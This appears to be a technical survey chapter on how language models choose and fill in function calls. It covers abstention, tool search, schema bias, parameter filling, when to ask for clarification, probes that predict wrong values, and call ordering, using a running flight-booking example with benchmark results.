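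Ross and colleagues trained two small models to see how this works out. One set of versions learned from ordinary function-calling examples. A second set also learned from examples of asking or declining. The third used preference training, in which the model sees a right and a wrong response to the same request:

| Model and training | Correct when a call is needed | Correct when no function fits |
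|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary examples | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| 4B, with asking and declining added | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| 4B, preference training | 54.0% | 77.4% |
| 8B, ordinary examples | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| 8B, with asking and declining added | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| 8B, preference training | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Simply adding the new examples made both models abstain too often. Preference training improved abstention more and did less harm to function calling, with no harm at all for the 8B model. A given model therefore does face a trade-off between abstaining and calling, but the training method can change it. To guard against overcaution, the preference data also included pairs in which the right response was a call.

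In *HobbyLM* (2026), adding multi-turn conversations to the training of a 500-million-parameter model raised its abstention score to 90.7% but lowered its accuracy on simple calls from 22.7% to 0.7%. Training on those conversations alone gave 95.3% on abstention and zero on simple calls. The paper attributes this to the prose summaries in the conversations, which trained the model to reply in text by default. The model's developers chose to force a call whenever functions are present, so the calling program has to decide when to abstain.

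### Catalogues with hundreds of functions

So far the model has had only four functions to choose from. A company that connects several MCP servers can easily have hundreds, and by default every schema goes into the model's input. Anthropic gives an example of five servers with 58 functions between them, which take up about 55,000 tokens before the user has typed anything. That is roughly 950 tokens per function. At the same rate, a travel company with 300 functions would use

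300 × 950 = 285,000 tokens.

The travel request needs four model outputs, counting the question about the passenger's name and the final confirmation, so the schemas alone would add up to 1.14 million input tokens. Caching can reduce the price of the repeats, but the schemas still take up space in the model's input. Schema sizes also vary a lot. In other Anthropic documentation, 50 functions take 10,000 to 20,000 tokens. At that rate, the 300 functions would take only 60,000 to 120,000 tokens per output.

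Long lists also make it harder to choose well. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* says Claude's accuracy starts to suffer at 30 to 50 functions, and describes a remedy in which the model uses one function to search for others. The developer still sends every schema with each request but marks most of them with `defer_loading: true`, and Anthropic's servers keep the marked ones out of the model's input. When the model needs a function that isn't there, it calls the search function, which searches names, descriptions and parameters and returns up to five matches unless the model asks for more. The matches' full schemas then enter the conversation, and the model calls one in the usual way.

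The search comes in two versions. In one, the model writes a regular expression, a pattern of characters such as `flight.*status`. In the other, it writes ordinary words, and the search ranks the functions with BM25, a formula that scores texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Developers can also supply their own search, such as one that turns texts into vectors to compare their meanings.

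In Anthropic's internal tests with large catalogues, search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74% and that of Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. The smaller gain for Opus 4.5, the later of these two 2025 models, suggests that stronger models cope better with long lists. Each search adds a step. Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most used functions always loaded and skipping search for catalogues of fewer than ten functions.

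A model that finds functions through search cannot call one that the search misses. Suppose a flight status function is named `qfs_v2` and described as "Queries FS." A search for "flight delay" finds nothing, and Anthropic's interface returns an empty list instead of an error. The model may then tell the user that no function can check delays. This looks like correct abstention, and a developer would need the search log to discover the mistake.

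The standard measure of retrieval is recall at *k*, the share of the needed functions that appear among the first *k* results. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) defines it and the hit rate at *k*, which is the share of requests with at least one needed function in those results. The travel request needs `search_flights`, `get_weather` and `book_flight`. If a search returns the first two but not `book_flight`, recall is two thirds and the request still counts as a hit, even though the model can't book the flight.

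Recent recall figures leave plenty of room for such misses:

- On LiveMCPBench, a benchmark built on MCP servers, *Tool-to-Agent Retrieval* (2025) reports recall of 0.61 for the first result, 0.77 for the first five and 0.83 for the first ten. These figures concern finding the server or agent that owns the right function.
- *Cartograph* (2026) found the right function in the first five results for 40 of 49 requests, or 82%, against 59% for a keyword search. Its makers wrote the requests themselves. The nine misses were mostly on servers with generic summaries such as "Server: hybrid-scraper. Contains 4 tool(s)."

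Recall is lower when a request needs several functions. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (2026) cites an earlier result in which a fine-tuned agent's recall fell from 92% on requests for one function to 77% on requests for several. If each of the three functions in the original travel request had an independent 77% chance of being found, all three would be found only 46% of the time. A larger *k* raises recall but gives the model more functions to choose from, and when *k* reaches the size of the catalogue, recall is 100% but the search no longer narrows the list. But a model can search again after a miss, and *TheMCPCompany* (2025) notes that it can sometimes finish a task without every function on the reference list, so a small difference in recall may not affect the outcome.

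### How the form of a schema biases the choice

A developer can describe the same operations in many ways. The two flight functions could keep their separate names, or become one function called `flights` with an `operation` argument that selects between them. A person could work with either. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) measure whether models can too, and they call the differences they found "schema bias".

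The researchers wrote 168 operations in 12 areas, such as heating, car navigation and calendars, and 2,748 requests that each need one to six calls. A program then rewrote the schemas into 31 other forms and translated every call back into the original operations. The tasks and the possible results stayed the same, so any change in success comes from the form of the schemas. A run succeeded only if it executed exactly the right operations with the right values. If a call did not fit the schema, the model received an error and could try again. The researchers tested nine open models on all the forms and two closed models, gpt-6-luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, on 13 of them.

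These are some of the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model that succeeded on 77% of the tasks with the original schemas:

| Change to the schemas | Success | With a one-sentence instruction | After training on mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all descriptions | 78% | 78% | 81% |
| Change the order of the arguments | 78% | 79% | 82% |
| Show all 168 functions, with the area added to each name | 70% | 70% | 76% |
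| Merge all functions in an area into one | 36% | 64% | 79% |
| Make the model list the functions first, then call through a generic one | 7% | 52% | 75% |

Removing descriptions or reordering the arguments within a function made little difference here, changing no open model's success by more than 4 points. Liu and colleagues didn't vary the order of the functions in the list. Replacing names with meaningless ones such as `fn_1748c5` lowered Qwen2.5-7B's success by 27 points but that of the other open models by at most 3. A clear name seems to make up for a missing description, and a clear description for a meaningless name. But on the Berkeley benchmark, where functions depend more on their descriptions, removing these lowered the score of the much stronger Qwen3.5-27B from 73% to 50%. Anthropic's advice to write detailed descriptions therefore still makes sense wherever the name alone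 doesn't explain the function.

The third row of the table mainly reflects the size of the list. With all 168 functions shown under their plain names, Qwen3-4B scored 71%, so the longer names lowered its score by about one point and the longer list by about six. The two closed models also did worst with forms that showed the whole catalogue, and their success varied by 32 points between the best and worst forms.

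Merging functions did the most damage among the changes that kept one call per operation. The open models lost a median of 19 points after mergers, while splitting functions into narrower ones was mostly harmless. Much of the loss came from invented function names. After a merger, the schema has a single function called `execute`, with `set_thermostat` as one possible value of its `operation` argument. Some models still called `set_thermostat` directly, though it was no longer a function. When Liu and colleagues ran such calls anyway, success rose by 38 points for Qwen3-4B and 69 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, because these models had picked the right operation but used its name as the function name.

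Forcing a valid first call with `tool_choice` is a simple remedy for this error. It raised Qwen3-30B-A3B from 7% to 74% on merged functions, but lowered the success of a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, by 12 points. Adding a sentence that explains the convention also helps in some cases, as the table shows. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of forms, shown in the last column, brought the largest gains without hurting the other forms, but the gains did not extend to kinds of change missing from the training. Another approach to the same problem is function masking, which hides names during training so that the model has to rely on descriptions.

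The most practical finding for a developer with a fixed model is that running about 100 real requests on each candidate form ranked the forms nearly as well as the full set did, with a correlation of 0.81. Short artificial instructions were less reliable, because a model could follow a convention in isolated calls but not within a task. A developer should run the comparison with real requests before merging functions such as `search_flights` and `search_flight_status`.

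### Recognising a wrong choice

Invented function names are the easiest failure to catch, because the program can check each name against its own list. Abdelaziz and colleagues report that Granite called a function that was not on offer in less than 10% of samples. Ross and colleagues included questions that came with no functions, and Llama 3.1 8B still chose a made-up call on 67% of them. GPT-4o's rate was 26%, but the subset used for closed models had only 18 such questions. Strict modes prevent invented names, but a model blocked from writing one may instead call a listed function that does something else.

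If a model calls the wrong one of two similar functions, the call can still pass every check on names and types. For example, if the model calls `search_flight_status` for someone who wants to buy a ticket, the result contains no fare, and the model may search again or make up a price. Developers can measure how often the model calls each function in place of the other by testing it on pairs of requests that differ only in which function they need.

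Needless calls add cost and delay, and sometimes make answers worse. Omitted calls leave no trace, since the output is just fluent prose. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call on problems they almost never solved unaided, which is where a function would help most. To find either kind of error, a developer can run the same requests with calls forbidden, forced and optional, as Wu and colleagues did. If forcing a call clearly improves the answers, the model has been leaving out calls that it needed.

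## Filling in the parameter values

After choosing `search_flights`, the model still has to write an origin, a destination and a date. This task is called slot filling, and *Getting the Parameters Right* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally. The model receives the schema *S* of one function, the user's instruction *I*, and the earlier calls with their outputs, *D* = {(*t*₁, *o*₁), (*t*₂, *o*₂), …}. It must then produce a set of arguments *p* that is valid, meaning it fits *S*, and correct, meaning its values match a reference answer. For the travel request, a search from Lisbon to Oslo would be valid but incorrect.

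When strong models get a call wrong, the call almost always still fits the schema. Yu and colleagues audited seven leading models and found that only 2.1% of the failed calls broke the schema. If such a model gets 65 calls in 100 wrong, constrained decoding would fix about one of them.

Weaker models break the schema more often. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, tested 18 open models on single calls from the Berkeley benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B got 10.5% of them wrong, with wrong values in 4.8% of all calls, wrong types in 2.7% and unreadable syntax in 2.0%. The tiny models that Shahriar and Mastoi tested usually failed at an earlier stage than filling in values.

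### Where values come from

The travel request needs values from six kinds of source:

| Source | In the travel example | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the request | "Lisbon" for the weather check | Putting it in the wrong parameter |
| Converted | "3 March" becomes 2027-03-03, "Oslo" becomes OSL | Wrong year, or wrong airport |
| Taken from context | "That day" means 3 March | Using a date the user has since changed |
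| Left at a default | `cabin` stays null | Choosing a cabin the user never mentioned |
| Copied from a result | `flight_id` from the flight search | Taking the ID of a neighbouring flight |
| Missing | `passenger_name` | Making up a name |

When a model takes parameter values from earlier in a conversation, it can miss later changes. *HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tests models on phone-assistant conversations in which users change their minds or refer to things with pronouns. Some of the 2024 models it tested kept a date of 1 June after the user had changed it to 8 July. GPT-4o coped well when users changed a value before the function ran, but when they changed it afterwards, the share of turns it completed before its first error fell from 68% to 56%.

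A model can copy a value from an earlier result only if the calling program has kept that value. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants to rent a car at Perth Airport. The search returns 8,560 characters, and the right vehicle ID starts at character 2,946. If the program saves space by keeping only the first 1,000 characters, the ID is lost. In this example, all four models checking another model's call rejected the correct ID because they could not see its source. A model writing the call from the same shortened result would have no ID to copy. A program that trims old results should therefore keep the identifiers that later calls need.

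A correct value may also appear nowhere in the conversation, like the 10 AM taxi time that the model worked out in Google's example. A program that rejected every such value would block this correct call along with calls that contain invented values.

### When to ask and when to infer

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests from underspecified ones. "Cancel my Lisbon flight" is ambiguous if the user has two such flights. A request to buy a ticket is underspecified if it doesn't name the passenger, even though its meaning is clear. Underspecification is harder to detect because the wording has only one reading and the model can silently assume the missing value.

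Asking about every gap would make the system tiresome to use. Decision theory offers a way to weigh a question against a guess. The value of a question is the expected result of acting after the answer, minus the expected result of acting now:

value = Σ*y* *p*(*y*) · max*a* E[*U*(*a*) | *y*] − max*a* E[*U*(*a*)]

Here *y* is a possible answer, *p*(*y*) is its probability, *a* is an action and *U*(*a*) is how much that action is worth to the user. Asking is worthwhile if this value is greater than the burden of the interruption.

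Suppose two people use the same travel account, and the conversation makes it 80% likely that Anna is the one flying. Booking for her without asking wastes a non-refundable 164-euro ticket one time in five, so asking first saves about 33 euros on average. If the model is similarly unsure which day's forecast the user wants, a wrong guess only requires another weather call, so the model should pick the more likely day and state which one it used.

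*Value of Information* (2026) describes a system that estimates these quantities with a language model. The model assigns probabilities to the possible hidden facts, simulates the user's answers and updates the probabilities after each one. The quality of the decision therefore depends on the accuracy of those estimates. Some systems instead ask whichever question reduces uncertainty most. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) shows that this rule is a special case in which asking carries no penalty and reducing uncertainty is the only goal. The rule ignores the stakes of a call, so it treats a weather check and a purchase alike.

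Sometimes the model can find a missing value by making another call. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model should look something up if a read-only call can settle it, and otherwise ask the user. For every assumption behind an action, the paper requires that the tool results show it is true, the user has confirmed it, or the model tells the user about it while the action can still be undone.

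One of their test requests is "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". The model must fill in a reservation ID, and the researchers varied what the search returned. They ran up to 36 earlier models, plus three recent ones (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra), on 16 tasks of this kind:

| What the search returned | Earlier models acted | Recent models acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
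| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

When the search result included the number of matches, the recent models always opened the second record and never acted without asking. When the result had neither a count nor a note, they acted on the first record as if it were the only one, because they had no sign of another. Developers can prevent this mistake by making search functions return every match, or at least the total number. A vague note is less useful because it stopped the recent models almost as often when only one record existed, so they would have asked many needless questions.

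Zhao and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt telling the earlier models to do only what the user's words authorised. When the count of matching records was two, this cut the models' rate of acting from 54% to 9%, but it also made most of them much less willing to act when only one record matched.

### What models do when a value is missing

A model that notices a gap in a request does not always ask about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that models often recognised that a question was ambiguous when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answered it directly when asked to respond. Adding retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification.

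The same reluctance appears in longer tasks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports on 100 sessions per model in which models did office tasks with missing information and could call a function named `ask_user`. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude's came 50% of the way through. A model booking travel might already have paid for the ticket by then.

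When a model guesses a missing value, the effects can remain even after the user supplies the correct one. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a user who asked to add a company's stock to a watchlist without naming the company. The model added Apple. When the user then named Zeta Corp, the model added that too but left Apple on the list.

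Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, measured how often models invent required values missing from a request. They tested nine open models, each with reasoning on and off, on 174 requests for medical-imaging and biomedical functions that each lacked at least one required value. The worst-performing model and reasoning setting invented the missing value in 62.1% of cases. Even Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning off, which was the most accurate on complete requests, did so in 27.6%.

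They also report that the models behaved correctly in at most 5.7% of these cases, but this figure is misleading. To count as correct, a model had to call the right function and leave the missing argument empty, so a model that asked "Which folder should I use?" instead of making a call failed. The rates of invented values don't have this problem, but they might have been lower if a system prompt had told the models to ask.

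Tzanis and Klontzas built an alternative that cannot invent values. Ordinary code collects every candidate value from the request and the schema, and a model that writes no text assigns a probability to each option. For free values such as names, numbers and file paths, the options include one for a value that the request does not specify. If a required value is missing, the program shows the user a fixed message with the parameter's name and description. Six versions of this system handled 86.2% to 93.7% of the incomplete requests correctly. Each version filled the gap in two to six cases with a value that the user had given for something else.

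On complete requests, where users state every value, the best version filled 97.0% of the values correctly and the best language model 97.2%, so good open models can already fill nearly all explicitly stated values. The fixed list of options mainly helps with missing values, and it cannot supply a value that requires reasoning beyond the rules in the code.

Wang and colleagues had already tried a milder division of work between model and code. Their model writes a partial call after every user message, and code checks it against the schema and triggers a question if anything is missing. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to work this way and trained another copy to decide when to ask. The partial-call version completed 84% of 100 test conversations and the other 68%. With so few conversations, the size of the gap is uncertain, but the design is easy to copy. A developer can make fields that may be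 missing nullable and have the program ask about any required information that comes back as null.

Their benchmark also shows that incomplete requests lead models to invent parameters. In the first turn, when information was still missing, 36.8% of Llama 3.1 8B's calls contained a parameter name that did not belong in the call, compared with 15.2% in the last turn. GPT-4o's rate fell only from 8.5% to 6.6%. These figures count invented names rather than invented values, so they are not comparable with Tzanis and Klontzas's.

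### ParamBench, a benchmark for difficult values

Parameters in business software are often harder to fill than a city and a date. Yu and colleagues released ParamBench in August 2026 to test such cases. It has 1,022 instances for 81 functions that manage cloud networks. Each instance specifies the function to call, so the model only has to fill in the arguments. The benchmark covers three sources of difficulty:

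- **Deep nesting.** A function that lists network routes takes a list of filters. Each filter is an object, and one of its fields is itself a list, so the model has to put the right value at the right depth.
- **Fields that depend on other fields.** `NextHopId` is required only when `NextHopType` is "RouterInterface". The schema usually doesn't enforce such rules, because the developers wrote them as prose in the field descriptions.
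- **Values from earlier calls.** The model has to find a network's ID in the output of one function, which may contain dozens of fields, and pass it to another.

The dependent fields may partly explain why so few failed calls broke the schema. If the rule about `NextHopId` exists only in prose, a call without that field still passes the schema check. Developers can catch these errors before the call runs by writing such rules as code or as conditions in the schema.

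A program grades every instance from four numbers: the nesting depth of the required fields (*d*), the number of fields that depend on another field (*c*), the number of values taken from earlier outputs (*t*), and how deep those values sit in the outputs (*e*). It checks the levels in order and assigns the first one that fits:

| Level | Conditions | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | *d* = 0, *c* = 0, *t* = 0 | 102 |
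| L2 | *d* ≤ 1, *c* = 0, *t* ≤ 1, *e* = 0 | 198 |
| L3 | *d* ≤ 2, *c* = 0 | 208 |
| L4 | *d* ≤ 3, *c* ≥ 1 | 256 |
| L5 | anything else | 258 |

The flight booking has flat parameters and takes one value, `flight_id`, from an earlier result. If `flight_id` is in a list of flights in that result, *e* is above zero and the booking is at L3.

Oddly, the rule puts a call with a nesting depth of three and no dependent fields at L5, but adding a dependent field moves it down to L4. The paper's sample L5 instance doesn't seem to follow the rule, because its four arguments are all flat, which should put it at L4 or below. It is still a good example of a hard call. The user asks for database performance curves from 03:00 to 09:00 Beijing time. The model has to take the database's ID from an earlier result, translate the request into three metric names, and convert the times to UTC, which moves the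 start to the previous day.

Broadly, the levels do track difficulty. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B filled 85% of the L1 test calls correctly and none of the L5 ones.

Some instances come from human-verified records of an agent diagnosing network faults. Yu and colleagues generated the hard instances from the schemas and kept those that passed structural checks. These checks confirm that the reference arguments fit the schema, but not that their values are right for the request. Some reference answers at the hard levels may therefore be wrong, which would lower every model's score. The large share of hard instances is also a design choice, so a model's average score does not estimate how often it would fail in ordinary network management.

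Leading models scored between 29% and 39% on the test instances without examples, and between 35% and 41% with three examples. These are exact-match scores, so a call with one wrong field counts as wrong. The models filled most fields correctly. Without examples, Claude Opus 4.7 had an F1 score of 77% over individual fields, but only 29% of its calls were entirely correct. As a rough guide, a model that fills each of five fields correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, gets all five right in about 33% of calls.

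Yu and colleagues also tested the models on six existing benchmarks, which they converted to the task of filling one call at a time. Without examples, Claude Opus 4.7 filled 33.4% of calls correctly on NESTFUL, a benchmark of nested calls. The model could write either a literal value or a label pointing to an earlier step, and was instructed to follow the convention in the examples or context. With no examples, it may have had to guess which form the benchmark required. Three examples raised its score to 42.0%, so some of the original errors probably came from using the wrong notation rather than from failing to find the value.

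### Predicting a wrong value before the model writes it

A model's internal activity contains information about whether its next value will be right. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers, at every position. Yu and colleagues took the hidden state *h*ⱼ just before the model wrote the value of parameter *j*, and trained a linear probe on it:

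*r*ⱼ = σ(*w* · *h*ⱼ + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight from *w*, adds the products and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability. A total of 3 gives a 95% chance that the value will be correct, and a total of −1 gives 27%. To train the probe, the researchers let the model generate values for requests with known answers and labelled each value as right or wrong. They did not change the model. The probe worked best on hidden states from a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.

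AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct value gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probe's AUC was 0.986, compared with 0.914 for the probability that the model itself assigned to its tokens.

A high AUC can still come from shallow cues. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a similar probe that predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests, with an AUC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so the paper also tests the probe after removing the linear effect of length. In ParamBench, some fields are much harder than others, so a probe could do well partly by recognising which field comes next. Yu and colleagues compare their probe with token probability, but not with a baseline that uses only the parameter's name.

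The probe also transfers poorly to NESTFUL, where its AUC fell to 0.770 for Qwen3-8B and 0.711 for Llama 3.1 8B, although it kept an AUC of 0.982 on the model's next training checkpoint.

Yeats and colleagues independently found much the same with probes that read the hidden state after the call was complete. On a set of about 35,000 function-calling requests, probes for wrong values reached an AUC of 0.92 to 0.98. When the researchers trained the probes on that set and tested them on the Berkeley benchmark, or the reverse, the AUC peaked at only 0.70 to 0.75. A developer would therefore need labelled calls to their own functions to train a probe. They would also need access to the model's internals, as with the classifiers that predict whether a call is needed.

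### Using the probe to select training data

Labelled calls are expensive because an expert has to check every field, but companies have plenty of unlabelled requests in their logs. Yu and colleagues use the probe to turn some of these requests into training data:

1. Fine-tune the model on a small labelled set.
2. Train the probe on this fine-tuned model, using the same set.
3. Have the model generate seven calls for each unlabelled request.
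4. Average the probe's scores over the arguments of each call, and keep the best call if its average exceeds a threshold, usually 0.9.
5. Fine-tune the original model again on the labelled calls and the selected ones.

Averaging can hide one bad value in a call with many arguments. If nine arguments score 0.99 and one scores 0.20, the average is 0.91 and the call still enters the training data.

The researchers compared this method with other ways of choosing the extra data, using five open models and seven benchmarks:

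| Training | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| None | 19.7% |
| Labelled calls only | 51.6% |
| Plus every self-generated call | 53.9% |
| Plus calls chosen by majority vote | 48.9% |
| Plus calls chosen by token probability | 44.2% |
| Plus calls chosen by the probe | 59.6% |

The probe's selection beat training on labelled calls alone in all 35 combinations of model and benchmark, which is convincing evidence that it helps. The size of the gain is less certain, because each combination is a single training run. Training one Qwen3-8B model on ParamBench with three random seeds gave scores from 25.9% to 33.8%, a spread about as large as the average gain of eight points. Some of the rival methods' low averages also come from runs that collapsed. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.8% on one benchmark with labelled calls alone, but 1.9% after selection by token probability.

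The starting point of 19.7% makes the total improvement look larger than most developers would see. It comes from base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, and which often failed to produce a readable set of arguments. The paper's appendix also has results for the instruction-tuned versions, which a developer would normally use:

| Exact match before and after probe-filtered training | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
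|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on ParamBench | 14.7% → 28.7% | 31.7% → 24.6–33.8% |
| Qwen3-14B on ParamBench | 24.9% → 35.8% | 26.3% → 33.1–38.2% |
| Qwen3-8B on ComplexFuncBench | 23.9% → 44.9% | 35.6% → 42.3% |
| Qwen3-14B on ComplexFuncBench | 15.6% → 44.0% | 36.6% → 41.8% |

The ranges come from several training variants. The method raised scores by roughly 5 to 12 points in three of the four rows for instruction-tuned models. Without further training, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B scored higher on ParamBench than the base version did after the full procedure. Training the instruction-tuned version brought no reliable gain.

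### Using the probe to choose between calls

The same probe can help when a model is in use. The model writes one call by picking the most likely token at every step and samples 12 more at random, and the probe scores all 13. The program then picks the highest-scoring call, combines the highest-scoring value for each field, or keeps the original values and drops fields that look doubtful. For example, it could remove a business-class setting that the user never requested. Yu and colleagues use the training data to choose among these strategies. Combining fields can produce a correct call when each candidate contains a different mistake, but it could also join values that are not allowed together.

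On ParamBench and ComplexFuncBench, reranking added an average of 4.6 points for models with the filtered training and 4.2 points for models without fine-tuning. Nearly all of this gain came from ParamBench. On ComplexFuncBench, reranking added only about one point after training, even though it required generating 13 calls instead of one.

### The comparison with leading models

Yu and colleagues write that Qwen3-8B, with both uses of the probe, reaches the level of leading models on all seven benchmarks and beats them on three. Its four rivals were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen-3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, none of them as new as the Claude and GPT models that Zhao and colleagues tested. These are the exact-match scores:

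| Benchmark | Trained and reranked Qwen3-8B | Leading models, three examples |
|---|---|---|
| ParamBench | 33.1% | 34.5–41.3% |
| NESTFUL | 38.8% | 31.0–42.0% |
| Seal-Tools | 82.4% | 79.0–79.8% |
| xLAM | 83.2% | 83.4–84.8% |
| Berkeley | 75.5% | 61.6–63.8% |
| API-Bank | 81.0% | 71.2–72.6% |
| ComplexFuncBench | 42.5% | 42.5–46.5% |

The small model trails all four rivals on ParamBench, which was built for the problem the method is meant to solve. It also had a large advantage on each benchmark, because it was trained on 150 to 500 labelled calls and 250 to 2,000 unlabelled requests, while its rivals were given three examples in their prompts. This training could therefore have taught it each benchmark's conventions as well as how to find values. Such conventions greatly affect scores. GPT-5.4 rose from 5.7% to 61.6% on the Berkeley benchmark when it was given three examples, because the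 scorer could not read the calls it wrote without them.

The conversion of the outside benchmarks may also have limited every model's score, because Yu and colleagues cut each earlier result to 280 characters. In a sample of 1,639 correct values from ComplexFuncBench, Ma and colleagues found that even a 1,000-character limit had cut 263 from a result. A model cannot copy a value that is missing from its input, which may help explain why all five models scored within four points of each other on that benchmark.

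The results are still encouraging for a company with a few hundred checked calls to its own functions, because an eight-billion-parameter model came close to much larger ones on most of these tests. But ParamBench covers only cloud networking, so the company would have to start from an instruction-tuned model and measure the gain on its own calls.

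## Putting calls in order and passing results between them

A nested call has to wait for the result it uses, so the model also has to make its calls in a workable order. In *Facilitating Multi-Turn Function Calling for LLMs via Compositional Instruction Tuning*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) give the example of booking the first flight from London to Edinburgh, where the model has to look up the schedule before it can book.

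A call can also change the result of a later call. Suppose a user asks the travel system to book a ticket and report how much is left in the travel budget. The function `get_budget()` doesn't use any output from the booking, but if it runs first, the booking will make its figure out of date. The `flight_id` in both the search and booking schemas hints that a booking needs a search, but nothing in the schemas indicates that the budget check should wait unless the developer adds this to its description.

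Conditions impose an order too. Because of the 200-euro limit in the original travel request, the booking has to wait for the fare.

### The travel request as a dependency graph

The dependency graph in the first section contained only function calls. This version adds the price check and the passenger's name, and each arrow points to the item that has to wait:

```
flight search    -> price check -> booking
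passenger's name -> booking
Oslo weather
Lisbon weather
```

A valid order starts with the items that no arrow points to: the search, the name and both weather checks. Removing these and their arrows once they are done leaves nothing pointing to the price check, so it comes next, followed by the booking. This method gets stuck only if the graph contains a loop, such as two calls that each need the other's result.

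The four function calls can be ordered in 24 ways, and the 12 that put the search before the booking are valid. If the user also wanted to fly only if Lisbon was dry, the booking would have to follow the Lisbon forecast as well, leaving 8 valid orders. A program that built the dependency graph from arguments alone would miss this dependency, because the booking takes no argument from the forecast.

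The model has to infer the graph from the request and the function descriptions. According to the survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), failures often come from building the wrong graph, even when each function is a sensible choice on its own.

### Deciding step by step or planning ahead

In the ReAct loop, the model reads each result before it decides what to do next. Suppose the user has said that the passenger is Anna Berg. With one call per step, the travel request runs like this:

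1. The model reasons that it needs fares and calls `search_flights`. The result lists flights at 164 and 210 euros.
2. It calls `get_weather` for Oslo and reads the forecast.
3. It calls `get_weather` for Lisbon and reads that forecast.
4. It picks the 164-euro flight, checks that the fare is under 200 euros and calls `book_flight`.
5. It reads the confirmation and answers the user.

If the model issues the first three calls together, the five outputs shrink to three.

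*ReWOO* (2023) separates planning from execution. A planner writes the whole sequence first, with placeholders such as `#E1` for results that do not exist yet. Workers then run the calls and replace each placeholder with a real result, and a solver writes the answer. For the travel request, the plan could look like this:

```
#E1 = search_flights("OSL", "LIS", "2027-03-03")
#E2 = get_weather("Oslo", "2027-03-03")
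#E3 = get_weather("Lisbon", "2027-03-03")
#E4 = cheapest_under(#E1, 200)
#E5 = book_flight(#E4, "Anna Berg")
```

The fourth line uses a function that the travel system did not have before. In the step-by-step run, the model compares the fares itself, but here it writes the plan before seeing any fares. The developer therefore has to supply code to compare them, or have a model do it partway through.

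Planning ahead uses fewer tokens because it needs only two model outputs, one for the plan and one for the answer. With the earlier catalogue of 300 functions, sending the schemas once to the planner instead of five times would save about 1.1 million input tokens. Caching or function search would make the saving smaller.

The step-by-step procedure handles unexpected results better. If the cheapest flight costs 210 euros, the model doesn't book it. In the planned version, `cheapest_under` returns nothing, and the program needs a rule that cancels the fifth line. If the 164-euro flight sells out before the booking goes through, the step-by-step model can read the error and search again. A fixed plan has no line for this, so the program has to send the error back to the planner. ReWOO's solver can partly make up for a failed step when it writes the answer, but it can't book a flight.

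A sensible compromise is to plan only as far as the next decision that depends on a result. The first plan would contain the search and the two weather checks, and the second would contain the booking. LLMCompiler, covered in the next section, also uses the graph to decide which calls can run at the same time. A plan can also be a short program. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* compares this format with JSON calls on chains of 2 to 20 calls.

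Whichever procedure a developer chooses, the model should not have to work out a long chain of results in a single output. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gave open models a list of one-line Python functions and asked for the value of several nested calls to them. With eight levels of nesting, eight of the models were right at most 15% of the time when they answered in a single output, but 43% to 99% of the time when they worked out one level per output. Three weaker models stayed below 7% either way. Placeholders also avoid the problem, because the program computes the intermediate values.

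### Getting the right value out of a result

Even in the right order, a nested call fails if it receives the wrong part of the earlier result. A less tidy version of the flight search might return this:

```json
{
  "currency": "EUR",
  "unit": "cent",
  "flights": [
    {"flight_id": "0377", "flight_number": "XY207",
     "base_fare": 13900, "total": 21000},
    {"flight_id": "0412", "flight_number": "XY311",
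     "base_fare": 14900, "total": 16400}
  ]
}
```

The model has to compare the `total` fields, because the first flight has the lower base fare but costs more overall. It must also read the totals as cents. If it treats 16,400 as a price in euros, it will reject a flight that costs 164 euros. It then has to copy the `flight_id` of the second flight in the list, not the similar-looking `flight_number`. The ID must remain a string, since converting "0412" to a number drops the zero, and 412 may belong to another flight or to none.

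In real results, these fields may sit among thousands of characters. ParamBench, described in the previous section, rates a call as harder if the value it needs lies deep inside an earlier output. With step-by-step calling, the model must also copy the value exactly, and some booking functions take arguments of nearly 600 characters. With a placeholder, the program copies the value, so the model cannot mistype it.

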